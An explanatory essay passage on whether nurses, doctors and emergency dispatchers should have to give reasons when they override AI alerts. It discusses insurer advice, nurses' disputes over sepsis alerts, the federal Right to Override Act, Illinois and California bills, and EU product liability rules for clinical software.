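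Even when all four conditions hold, the duty is modest. Berz extends the rule in *Price v Cwm Taf* from guidelines to software, so an override needs a reasoned explanation based on the particular patient or a recognised limitation of the tool. If the nurse on the surgical ward records that the man's pulse settled after he had pain relief, that should be enough. Berz says that unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction alone does not justify declining to use an endorsed tool at all, and she would presumably be as strict about an override.

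She then asks for a broader record of how the clinician "accepted, modified, or set aside" the output. The legal burden of justification falls on the clinician who departs from an endorsed tool, but a clinician who follows the tool must also record how they weighed it. This fits her view that blind reliance can itself be negligent. She expects those who deploy the software to make sure the record can be kept, or risk an adverse inference.

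### A cardiac arrest prompt that shows no grounds

Copenhagen's software is a good test of these conditions because it gave dispatchers only a warning. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one model transcribed the call and a second classified the text, without explaining the result.

If an English ambulance service used a similar tool that regulators had approved, its use would be lawful. The tool would be applicable to the call, because the line is clear and the husband is standing next to his wife. Endorsement is a larger assumption, since an ambulance service's own decision to buy the software is hardly the independent assessment that Berz has in mind. Even if NICE had recommended the tool, the prompt would not be interpretable, because the dispatcher couldn't tell whether the software had reacted to the snoring noise, the husband's words,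 or a television in the background. On Berz's conditions, the dispatcher would therefore have no duty to follow the prompt and no special burden to explain why she overrode it. Berz writes about doctors and doesn't discuss dispatch software, but nothing in her reasoning suggests that dispatchers should face a stricter rule.

*Holding AI to Account* (2022) describes studies of radiologists whose software marked suspicious areas on mammograms without explaining the marks. The radiologists had to work out what might account for each one. A dispatcher who must justify rejecting an unexplained alert is in a worse position, because a mark on a mammogram at least shows the radiologist where to look. The dispatcher would have to guess the reasons for the alert before she could respond to them.

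The dispatcher still may not ignore the prompt. Berz's point that a grave but unexplained result may call for further inquiry should apply to rejecting a warning as much as to relying on one, so the dispatcher's main duty is to check. Berz also wants institutions to record how clinicians weigh AI advice, seemingly whether or not the four conditions are met, and she worries most about software whose workings nobody can see. A dispatcher might therefore have no burden to justify her override, even though her service ought to record it.

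*To explain or not to explain?* considers leaving the Copenhagen tool unexplained, and concludes that only excellent performance in robust randomised trials could then justify its widespread use. Someone who accepted such trials as enough to justify using the tool might also accept them as enough to require dispatchers to give reasons for their overrides. That is a lower bar than Berz sets, and the disagreement is over whether a person can fairly owe reasons for overriding a warning that came with none. Her answer seems better for a legal burden, where the operator or her employer may lose the case because of a bad explanation. It is less persuasive for a tick-box whose only purpose is to improve the software.

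The maker could try to satisfy Berz by having the tool show the grounds for its alerts. Since the Copenhagen tool worked from a transcript, a later version might highlight the phrases that weighed most in the prediction. But the dispatcher would have to read them while listening to the husband, and Berz concedes that such displays can overwhelm the people they are supposed to help. Reading the phrases would also use up some of the time the dispatcher has to meet the duty that showing them would create.

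Berz distinguishes tools that improve diagnosis from tools that mainly make the work more efficient, and considers reliance on the latter riskier. Seattle's nurse-line prompts, which suggest diverting a caller from the ambulance queue, look more like efficiency tools. By her reasoning, a dispatcher therefore has more to explain when following a prompt than when overriding it.

### What malpractice insurers advise

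Malpractice insurers take a similar view about records. PICA's *AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) advises physicians to document how they evaluated any AI recommendation that influenced a decision, and whether they accepted, modified or rejected it on the basis of clinical findings. This is close to Berz's wording, but PICA sells malpractice insurance, and the article ends with an offer of a free quote. CRICO (2025), which insures Harvard's hospitals and doctors, recommends recording when and how clinicians use AI recommendations and the reasons for their decisions, and describes this as a strong defence against malpractice allegations. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that Peter Kolbert, a claims executive at Healthcare Risk Advisors, told clinicians in a white paper for another insurer, The Doctors Company, to document everything they do.

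Risk managers seem particularly concerned about undocumented overrides. Sue Boisvert of The Doctors Company predicted to MDedge that a clinician would one day go against an AI recommendation, rightly or wrongly, and neglect to document the reasoning. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* lists "Did they override it, and why?" among the key questions about a clinician's records. In England, NHS Resolution tells health service bodies to keep an audit trail of how staff considered AI outputs and to document any reasons for following or overriding them. It adds that the clinician must be able to interpret a recommendation, which is one of Berz's conditions. NHS Resolution has a financial interest in the matter because it indemnifies the bodies it advises.

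Guidance differs on whether clinicians should record agreeing with an AI tool, overriding it, or both. Clyde & Co, a law firm with insurers among its clients, recommends that clinicians who consult chatbots document why they agreed with the output, and doesn't mention disagreement. *AI in Clinical Practice*, from the insurer CM&F, suggests a note when a tool, such as one that produces a risk flag, has contributed to a clinical decision. Read literally, neither covers a nurse who looks at a sepsis alert and dismisses it. The Federation of State Medical Boards instead asks for a written rationale when a doctor departs from a recommendation. An operator who wanted to satisfy all three would have to write something every time. According to a 2026 commentary in Physicians Practice, clinical records can be expected to develop in that direction, with entries on whether the provider corroborated,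 questioned or overrode the AI, and why.

Insurers have an interest in requiring reasons because they pay to defend and settle claims, and a claim with good notes is easier to defend. A division of CRICO analysed more than 65,000 closed malpractice cases and found documentation failures in 20% of them, according to the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts. Half of the cases with such failures ended in severe injury or death, compared with 41% of the others. This doesn't show that better notes prevent injuries, because lawyers and reviewers may look harder for gaps when a patient has died. It does explain why insurers would like more notes, though hospitals and dispatch centres, rather than insurers, have to find the staff time to write them.

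The insurers' advice is also precautionary. Deepika Srivastava, the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that there had been no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central. The insurers are extrapolating from long experience of ordinary claims, in which a missing note is often damaging. That is reasonable, but their experience is evidence about what helps defendants, and it provides little evidence about whether patients do better when operators write down their reasons.

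### Seconds on the telephone

A dispatcher could accept everything so far and still object that the duty is impossible to carry out, because she has only seconds and the caller is still talking. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the report of the Copenhagen trial, estimates that dispatchers with access to the alerts would have recognised cardiac arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average had they heeded them. Typing a sentence could take that long. The delay would do the most harm when the override was mistaken, because she would be typing "patient breathing" when she could be asking another question that might reveal that the patient wasn't.

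A dispatcher may also be unable to say what her reason was. After hearing thousands of frightened callers, she may conclude from something in a husband's voice, or a sound in the room, that his wife has fainted, without being able to name what she heard. Requiring a reason won't make the judgment any clearer to her. She may invent something plausible, or give up a sound judgment because she can't defend it in a text box. On this view, a duty to give reasons favours the judgments that are easiest to explain, which aren't always the best ones.

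Supporters can reply that the dispatcher could choose from a handful of codes after the call: the patient was awake, the caller confirmed normal breathing, the caller wasn't with the patient, the alert came too late to matter. She wouldn't have to write a sentence, and the total work would be small. The software's accuracy figures imply roughly 4,400 false alerts across the 169,049 calls in the Copenhagen analysis. If every one had reached a dispatcher who overrode it and spent five seconds on a code, the coding would have taken about six hours in total.

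Letting dispatchers enter their reasons after the call answers most of the objection about time. However, the next call may already be waiting, and a dispatcher who enters her reasons at the end of a shift may have forgotten them or learned how the patient fared. Dispatch has an advantage over a hospital ward because the centre normally records its calls, so even a brief code such as "confirmed normal breathing" can be checked against the recording.

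The reply works less well for judgments that are hard to put into words. A code for "own judgment, no specific ground" would let the dispatcher be honest, but it would also be the quickest choice for someone who hadn't thought about the alert. A supervisor could deal with this by listening to a sample of the calls with that code, but would then be relying mostly on the recording and very little on the reason. The code would still establish that the dispatcher had seen the alert.

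A centre that asked for reasons only when something had gone wrong would hear only about mistaken overrides. This would take even less work. The trial's researchers calculated that heeding the alerts would have caught 54 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, and a centre could easily interview staff about 54 calls. But it would learn nothing about the thousands of false alerts, and its staff would soon associate being asked for a reason with being in trouble.

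For emergency care, Berz suggests another approach, automatically sending disagreements between clinician and software to human review. In a dispatch centre, a colleague might join the call whenever a dispatcher dismissed a cardiac arrest alert, and might hear the gasping that the dispatcher had mistaken for breathing. That could help the patient during the call, which a written reason can't do. Berz acknowledges that second opinions are expensive. With more than four false alerts for every correct one, most second opinions would confirm that the dispatcher had been right. The reply to the objection is plausible, but no dispatch service appears to have published a test of it.

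## The case for a protected right to override

Most schemes for collecting reasons show them to the operator's employer, which can also discipline her. Nurses' unions therefore worry more about what happens to a nurse after an override than about how she explains it. The Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story from March 2025, reports that National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals. The union wants a say in how hospitals use AI, and protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice. PASNAP, a Pennsylvania nurses' union, argues similarly in *Patient Advocacy* that staff must keep challenging AI at the bedside.

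The unions argue that a nurse knows things about the patient that the software has no data on. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that medical records leave out how a patient walks or answers questions, which clinicians notice. A nurse who expects punishment for acting on that knowledge will tend to follow the alert, so the hospital's assurance that a human makes the decision means little.

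### The nurses' cases

The best-known case comes from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the software had not allowed for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and could face discipline if she overrode it and was mistaken. She drew his blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative. By her account, the hospital's rules made her defer to an alert she did not believe.

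UC Davis told the Journal that its sepsis protocols are recommendations. It said a nurse who feels strongly that an alert makes no sense for a patient should use her judgment and contact the physician, and that she would not face discipline "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care." Both accounts could be true if the policy was more lenient than the nurses believed, but nurses act on their understanding of the policy. The negative test doesn't show that drawing the blood was a mistake, because when most alerts are false, most tests will come back negative even if testing is sensible.

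Scientific American describes a dispute that ended differently. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

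The alert may well have been right about the sepsis, but Hart objected to the standard treatment that came with it. He immediately gave a specific reason, which the doctor accepted, though he was fortunate that a doctor was within earshot. His case is good evidence that nurses need to be able to refuse, but it doesn't support letting them refuse without giving a reason.

Surveys suggest that other nurses are in Beebe's position. In a National Nurses United poll of 1,042 registered nurses, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Among those nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the software, 31% said they were not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. About 160 nurses, or 16% of the whole sample, therefore reported both such prompts and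 a restriction on overriding them. The union was campaigning on the subject, and some of the prompts concerned staffing, so the figure is a rough indication at best. In a larger union survey in 2024, two-thirds of more than 2,000 nurses said their own assessment had disagreed with a computer's prediction, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026).

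The Markup reported on advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, which serves more than 9 million Californians. Pa Vue, a nurse who has attended performance meetings as a union representative, said she had seen colleagues receive lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations. Another union steward, speaking about pressure to keep calls short, said she had not seen anyone fired for it. Kaiser replied that it does not assess nurses on average call length and that people review the output of its tools, but it declined to answer questions about automated systems in its call centres, including their use in evaluating nurses. It therefore neither confirmed nor specifically denied Vue's claim. If she is right, the penalty for an override can be a slightly worse monthly score, which is harder to challenge than a dismissal.

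A Kaiser advice nurse can also be faulted for doing too little. According to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Failure to refer patient to emergency room* (2022), Christina Flach called Kaiser's helpline because her 54-year-old husband, Kenneth, had been weak and wheezing for six days and was coughing up orange mucus. The nurse, Cynthia Girtz, booked him a telephone appointment. After about three minutes, a doctor diagnosed a respiratory infection and prescribed a cough suppressant and rest. Kenneth went to an emergency room the next day with pneumonia and septic shock, and later died. His family claimed that Girtz should have contacted the on-call doctor or sent him to an emergency room, and that the doctor should have ordered an X-ray. In February 2022 an arbitrator awarded almost $3 million.

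The case often comes up in discussions of nurses and algorithms, but the Reporter's summary does not mention software or suggest that Girtz disagreed with a recommendation. Flach's widow took a different lesson from it, the importance of seeing a doctor in person, according to KTVU's *California widow wins $3M after tennis star husband dies of sepsis*. The award is best read as showing how much can depend on an advice nurse's freedom to send a caller to hospital. If software recommended waiting on a call like that one, a scoring system that discouraged the nurse from overriding it would be dangerous.

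### What the Right to Override Act would do

Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate with Senator Richard Blumenthal on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. No later step is known. Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, welcomed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

The bill covers decision-support software that produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, whether it was trained on data or follows rules written from clinical guidelines, so Kaiser's advice software would probably count even if it contains no machine learning. The bill protects health care professionals who are, or must be, licensed, registered or certified under federal or state law. Hospital nurses and doctors qualify, as do the nurses on Seattle's nurse line. An ordinary dispatcher probably doesn't, unless she holds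 a medical certificate or her state certifies dispatchers as providing health care. The dispatcher who took the call about the woman in the kitchen could therefore have less protection than the nurse she might have transferred it to.

Employers would have to adopt a policy that lets a professional override the software "in a timely manner" when she judges at the time that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The requirement seems aimed at a situation that, MeriTalk reported, Markey described at a hearing, in which a nurse needs permission from a supervisor "three floors away" to override. It covers only decisions within the professional's scope of practice. If a doctor had signed a standing order for blood tests after every sepsis alert, a hospital could argue that a nurse in Beebe's position had no authority to cancel them, and the bill might not help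 her.

The ban on retaliation would prevent an employer from taking an "adverse employment action" because a professional overrode the software in line with the policy. That term includes dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a retaliatory investigation, and an adverse evaluation or performance review, so it would cover the lower scores that Vue described. Separate protections apply to staff who complain, give evidence, or discuss a possible violation with a co-worker.

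The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for a repeated one. The professional could also sue, even if her contract had an arbitration clause, for up to three times her losses plus between $5,000 and $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override. For complaints to the Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from a whistleblower law for airline workers. The employee would have to show that the protected conduct contributed to the employer's action. The employer would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

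The bill would also require every employer using such software to have a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on policy and meet at least quarterly. A case at UC Davis suggests what it might do. In 2023 the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to ask for a formal discussion beforehand. Managers told the nurses that the device could help catch strokes early, and Beebe objected that heart rate and breathing change late in a stroke. According to Scientific American, the hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The bill would give nurses without such a contract a regular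 way to raise concerns like hers. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them.

The limits on data are harder to interpret. "Override data" means any data related to following or departing from the software's outputs, so it includes data on nurses who always agree as well as those who rarely do. The employer's policy must prohibit sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group if someone could reasonably infer who is in it. On a ward with three night nurses, that might rule out sharing even a ward total. MeriTalk summarizes the bill as keeping clinicians' identities anonymous, but the bill does not require the employer to remove names from its records.

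The bill also does not define "sharing". If the word includes sending a nurse's log to her manager, the manager could hardly check it for the patterns of carelessness or prejudice that supporters of recorded reasons want to find. If it covers only sending the log to outsiders, such as the software's maker, the manager may read everything. The health secretary could settle this by regulation, because the bill lets the department make rules.

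The ban on sharing has two exceptions. An employer may disclose the data when telling a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in that patient's care, and in a civil, criminal or administrative action involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. The lawyer of a patient who sues could therefore see the nurse's record even if her colleagues could not. Employers may also still review how well the software performs.

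### Whether an employer may still ask why

The Right to Override Act doesn't prevent an employer from asking for a reason. The protection against retaliation even seems to depend on someone being able to find out the reason, because it covers only overrides that the professional judged appropriate for the patient or legally necessary. A bare log won't show whether a nurse made that judgment, so the employer has to ask her or read her notes. A reason written at the time would also help a nurse who brought a complaint.

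The bill would still restrict how employers ask for reasons. A compulsory text box that delayed an urgent override might breach the timeliness requirement. Asking every nurse the same question is ordinary record-keeping, but calling in only the nurse who overrides most often could be a retaliatory investigation. A nurse who refused to answer would be in a weaker position, since the employer could say it was disciplining her for an incomplete record and not for the override. She could reply that requiring paperwork only from those who disagree with an alert is itself a penalty for disagreeing. That reply would be much weaker if nurses also had to give reasons for following alerts.

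Some supporters of the right to override would probably prefer that nobody had to explain, since nurses and dispatchers can't always put a judgment into words. Beebe told Scientific American that she sometimes feels uneasy about a patient just from how their skin looks or feels. There is evidence that such unease is informative. Researchers at Columbia University built a model called Concern that scores patients by how often nurses check on them and by notes such as "seems off", and Becker's Hospital Review reports that in initial results it warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. But this finding is about nurses' worries, and it doesn't show that a nurse's intuition is equally reliable when she overrides a sepsis alert because she thinks the patient is fine.

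### Illinois and Massachusetts

Several states have considered their own bills, including California, whose legislature passed AB 2575 with protection against retaliation over AI outputs (National Nurses United, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804*, which Representative Bob Morgan introduced in the 2025–2026 session, is the most useful comparison because it deals with reasons directly. The bill is not known to have advanced since then. It would require a registered nurse to "document the rationale for accepting or rejecting any output from artificial intelligence." This is a heavy duty, because a nurse who receives a dozen alerts in a shift would have to write a dozen rationales, including for the false ones she dismissed in seconds.

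Hart's note would have needed only a few words about the dialysis catheter. If the charge nurse had been using the alert in the same way, she would also have had to explain why she accepted it, and "the protocol requires it" would have been a weak explanation when there was a visible reason not to follow the protocol.

In return, the Illinois bill would require employers to train nurses in the software's known failures and give them access to the data and key factors behind any recommendation used in direct patient care. That comes close to Berz's condition that clinicians should be able to interpret a tool before the law makes them justify departing from it. The bill would also forbid retaliation against a nurse who in good faith refuses "use or delegation" when patient safety requires it. But a nurse who uses the software and then rejects its output has not obviously refused to use it,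 so the bill clearly requires her to explain an override, while its protection for making one is less clear. A nurse who didn't keep the required notes could also put her licence at risk, because a material violation of the state's nursing law is already a ground for discipline.

If Congress passed the Right to Override Act and Illinois passed its own bill, both could apply, because the federal act would not displace state law or union contracts. An Illinois nurse would then have a clear right to override and a clear duty to write down why.

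The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect the independence of clinical decision making* (2025) would stop organisations that pay clinicians from steering their decisions through discipline, threats or "excessive pressure", and from setting up the medical record so that it significantly limits the orders a clinician can choose. A hospital that pushed a doctor to follow sepsis alerts might break these rules, but they protect only physicians and certain advanced practice nurses who can work independently, so Beebe and Hart would probably gain nothing. Much of the bill restricts who may own a medical practice, and it contains nothing about AI or giving reasons. A committee reported it favourably on 2 April 2026, but on 30 April it went into a study order, which in Massachusetts usually ends a bill's chances for the session. A separate bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative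 to the use of artificial intelligence*, covers insurers' algorithms, not bedside alerts.

### Careless overrides

A hospital could fairly object that these protections would cover careless nurses too. Suppose a nurse who has seen 20 false sepsis alerts in a week dismisses the next one without looking at the patient, who does have sepsis. The federal bill's test is whether the override was appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional," and the bill doesn't say that the judgment must be reasonable.

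The bill partly addresses this problem. It expressly preserves malpractice and negligence claims, so the patient could still sue. Its ban on retaliation applies to employers, so a state nursing board could presumably still discipline her. And a nurse who never considered the alert hasn't exercised judgment, though that would be hard to prove if she said she had considered it. The employer might also discipline her for something else, such as missing a scheduled check on the patient, but it would have to be ready to prove that this was the real reason.

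Lawsuits are a poor way to catch carelessness, since most careless overrides do no harm and produce no claim. The hospital could also have to pay for an unreasonable but honest override while the law forbade it to give the nurse a bad review. The unions can answer that the hospital chose the software and sets the staffing. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser in Modesto, California, estimated to Scientific American that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser said that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously. A nurse who has stopped taking alerts seriously may have been careless, but her employer may have contributed a good deal to that carelessness.

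The Illinois bill would make carelessness easier to detect because it protects only overrides made in good faith and requires the nurse to leave a rationale that somebody can compare with the patient's chart. UC Davis's stated practice suggests a simpler compromise: an employer may discipline a nurse for an override only if it was blatantly below the standard of care. That rule would protect Beebe and Hart, but probably not the nurse in the corridor. None of the three bills contains such a test.

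## The case for moving liability to institutions and developers

Protecting a nurse from punishment doesn't determine who compensates the patient. Doctors, unions and legal scholars who want institutions and software makers to bear that cost argue that an operator who can only accept or reject a message, without seeing what produced it, shouldn't be blamed when the message is wrong.

### The thyroid nodule

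*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, describes an ordinary case in which a hormone specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the software then proves right, the patient suffers from the delay and the specialist may be liable.

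The Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can reliably catch a complex system's errors while looking after patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call that assumption fragile and say it makes clinicians the final guarantors of the software's safety.

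The specialist is better placed than most operators because they can look at the ultrasound image. A dispatcher has a frightened caller's description and an alert that comes without reasons. The case for moving the blame elsewhere is stronger when the operator has less evidence apart from the alert.

Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and his colleagues described the same problem in the Future Healthcare Journal in 2024, and warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks". They objected to the usual design, in which the software makes a recommendation and the clinician quickly checks that it seems sensible. The clinician is then legally responsible for a recommendation she neither understands nor controls, and has less opportunity to do what she does best, such as working out what the patient wants. They therefore proposed changing what the software does, as well as who pays when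 it fails.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named a more general pattern, the "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

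Elish's work doesn't show how much blame an operator deserves, because she studied how people explain accidents, and the pilots she discussed did make serious errors. There is also little evidence yet that clinicians are held liable for AI mistakes, and an English hospital nurse has more to fear from complaints and discipline than from damages.

The argument from control doesn't depend on such evidence. The maker chooses how readily the software raises an alert, and the employer chooses whether to test it on local patients and how many staff to have on duty. In the invented dispatch example, the software produced about 50 false alerts in 1,000 calls. A maker that halved this number would spare dispatchers 25 checks per 1,000 calls at every centre using the product, a reduction that a dispatcher could not achieve by trying harder.

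### How the blame reaches the operator

Software contracts commonly say that the product does not replace professional judgment and that the customer is responsible for how staff use it. Ross Koppel and David Kreda argued in JAMA in 2009 that such terms had made American vendors of health software virtually free of liability, even when clinicians had followed the vendor's instructions. Their article predates the alerts discussed here, but these terms still work the same way. A contract between vendor and hospital can't stop a patient, who never signed it, from suing the vendor. If the contract contains an indemnity, though, the hospital has to reimburse the vendor for whatever the patient wins.

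A sign-off clause requires a clinician to confirm that she has reviewed an output before anyone acts on it. Confirming may take one click. The record shows that a qualified person approved the result, but not whether she had the time or information to check it.

In court, an American software maker may borrow a rule from drug cases. Under that rule, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The software maker can argue that it told the hospital about the product's limits and that the staff should have allowed for them. It may also claim that the staff's failure to override the software was a superseding cause.

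Suppose the man with the clot in his lung dies after the nurse and doctor follow a false sepsis alert, and a jury values his family's loss at $1 million. The jury assigns 40% of the fault to the maker for testing the product badly, 40% to the hospital for installing it without checking it, and 20% to the staff for not examining him properly. The maker then pays $400,000, unless a cap on damages or a rule that makes one defendant cover another's share changes the amount. The maker pays nothing if it persuades the jury that the staff's failure was a superseding cause.

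That defence should fail fairly often. American courts generally accept a later act as superseding only if it was so unusual that the earlier party had no reason to expect it, and a busy nurse who trusts a false alert behaves much as research on automation bias predicts. But even a weak defence helps a maker, because the family's lawyer must allow for it when deciding what settlement to accept.

### California's AB 2575

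A California bill that Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026, AB 2575, would have abolished this defence for clinical software. It would have stopped a developer from escaping liability altogether by blaming the person who failed to override the AI. A 2025 state law, AB 316, already prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

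The bill changed considerably as it moved through the legislature, and some summaries still describe abandoned versions. The April column in this comparison draws on *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The June column draws on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), and the final column follows the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026).

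| | April | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to staff | Details of each tool, and notice that staff may override it | Details on request, and a yearly reminder of the right to ask | None |
| Who would lose the defence | Anyone who developed, modified or used the tool | Anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed it | Same as June |
| Protection for staff | For overriding or complying | For overriding or relying, if that was the sole reason for the punishment | Same as June, with more exceptions |

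The final text would have applied the bar to the hospital as well as the software company. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) had summarised the April clause as a limit on developers. Including hospitals matters in California because the state generally forbids them to employ doctors, so a hospital that installed a bad sepsis alert could otherwise argue that an independent doctor should have overridden it.

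Despite the bar, a defendant could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or ask the jury to put part of the fault on the nurse. In the example above, the maker would have kept its argument for paying $400,000 but lost its argument for paying nothing. The bar also did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so a family doctor who had chosen the software for her own practice could presumably still have argued that someone else's failure to override it ended her liability.

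Between June and September, legislators also added a clause that let defendants show that they had taken reasonable precautions, including "clear and conspicuous disclosures and disclaimers" to the hospital or practice, and at about the same time they removed the duty to inform staff. A maker could therefore have defended itself with a warning that the nurse had never seen and nobody was required to show her.

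The employment clause would have forbidden employers to punish a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" her override of an alert or her reliance on one. Covering both choices is sensible, because a nurse who follows a bad alert may need as much protection as one who rejects a good one. The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care, exercise independent judgment and follow her employer's written policies, except any policy that required her to defer to the software. An employer could probably have required her to record her reasons for an override, since that would not have required her to agree with the alert. This protection was weaker than that in the federal Right to Override Act, because an employer with another genuine reason for the punishment could have avoided the ban.

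The bill would have done little for dispatchers. Its employment protections covered direct patient care, which may not include talking to a caller, and a maker could have argued that a dispatcher is not a "health care worker" under the liability clause. The bill also covered only AI systems that infer their outputs from the data they receive. A sepsis alert that goes off when temperature and pulse pass fixed limits might not qualify, although nurses find such alerts just as hard to ignore.

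More importantly, the liability clause covered only a failure to override, so it would have helped a clinician who trusted a bad alert. If the thyroid specialist in the BMJ example rejects the flag and the nodule is cancerous, the software was right, and the patient has no obvious claim against its maker. The specialist would still have faced the claim for delay.

### The veto

The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, opposed the bill, as did hospitals, insurers and the state's Chamber of Commerce. On 28 August, 18 of the 40 senators voted for it, too few to pass it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). Senators amended the bill and reconsidered it, and both houses approved it on 31 August.

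Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards (Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026)). The drafters had evidently expected the second objection, because they specified in the final text that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom didn't discuss the superseding-cause clause in his veto message. The legislature could therefore reintroduce that clause on its own without contradicting the message.

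The same day, Newsom signed other bills that unions had wanted. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of the nine AI bills on their list became law. From January 2027, AB 1979 will require health facilities and practices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. SB 503 will require makers to tell their customers about foreseeable risks of bias and how they evaluated the product. From July 2027, SB 947 will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing staff based on software output alone. If a call centre's software scored staff on how often they agreed with alerts, a manager would need other evidence before firing someone.

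AB 1979 without AB 2575 could make the operator's position worse. A maker's lawyer will be able to tell a jury that state law guaranteed the nurse's freedom to disagree with the alert, and that she didn't use it. Bihorac asks what happens when using that freedom "means resisting a system the institution has purchased, integrated, and encouraged everyone to use." The unions' own slogans could also be used against nurses. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense" in National Nurses United's press release supporting the bills, and a company could use the same description to blame a nurse for missing its mistake.

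### Europe's revised product liability law

European patients will soon have a better claim against software makers than Californians have. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. The 1985 directive had left it unclear whether software was one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law. Under it, a patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

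The directive already contains the substance of AB 2575's liability clause, and in one respect goes further. A maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. In the sepsis example, it would owe the family the full $1 million, not just its 40% share, though it might recover some of that from the hospital under national law. It also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract. Both rules carry over from the 1985 directive, but they matter more now that the directive plainly covers software.

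Patients will also get help with proof. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the patient has a plausible case. If technical complexity makes the defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

Proving a defect may still be hard, because a single false alert doesn't make software defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody expects an early-warning system to be right every time. Its instructions count towards what people may expect, so a maker can argue that its alerts are only prompts for trained staff to check. The patient's lawyer can reply that the law also considers how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If tired staff predictably approve alerts without checking them, an instruction to check may not protect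 the maker.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so many hospitals will go on using software under the old ones for years. They don't apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old directive and may not cover software. A hospital that merely uses a product isn't liable under the directive, although one that builds its own sepsis software might count as the maker. Like AB 2575, the directive offers little to a patient whose dispatcher rejected a correct alert, because the product worked, so that patient still has to sue the dispatcher or the dispatcher's employer.

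### When the employer requires the software

A policy of the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, comes closer to covering both kinds of mistake. Under the policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm, and anyone who mandates a system's use in a way that keeps others from reducing the risk should bear all the applicable liability. The policy also calls for makers of systems that diagnose autonomously to accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance.

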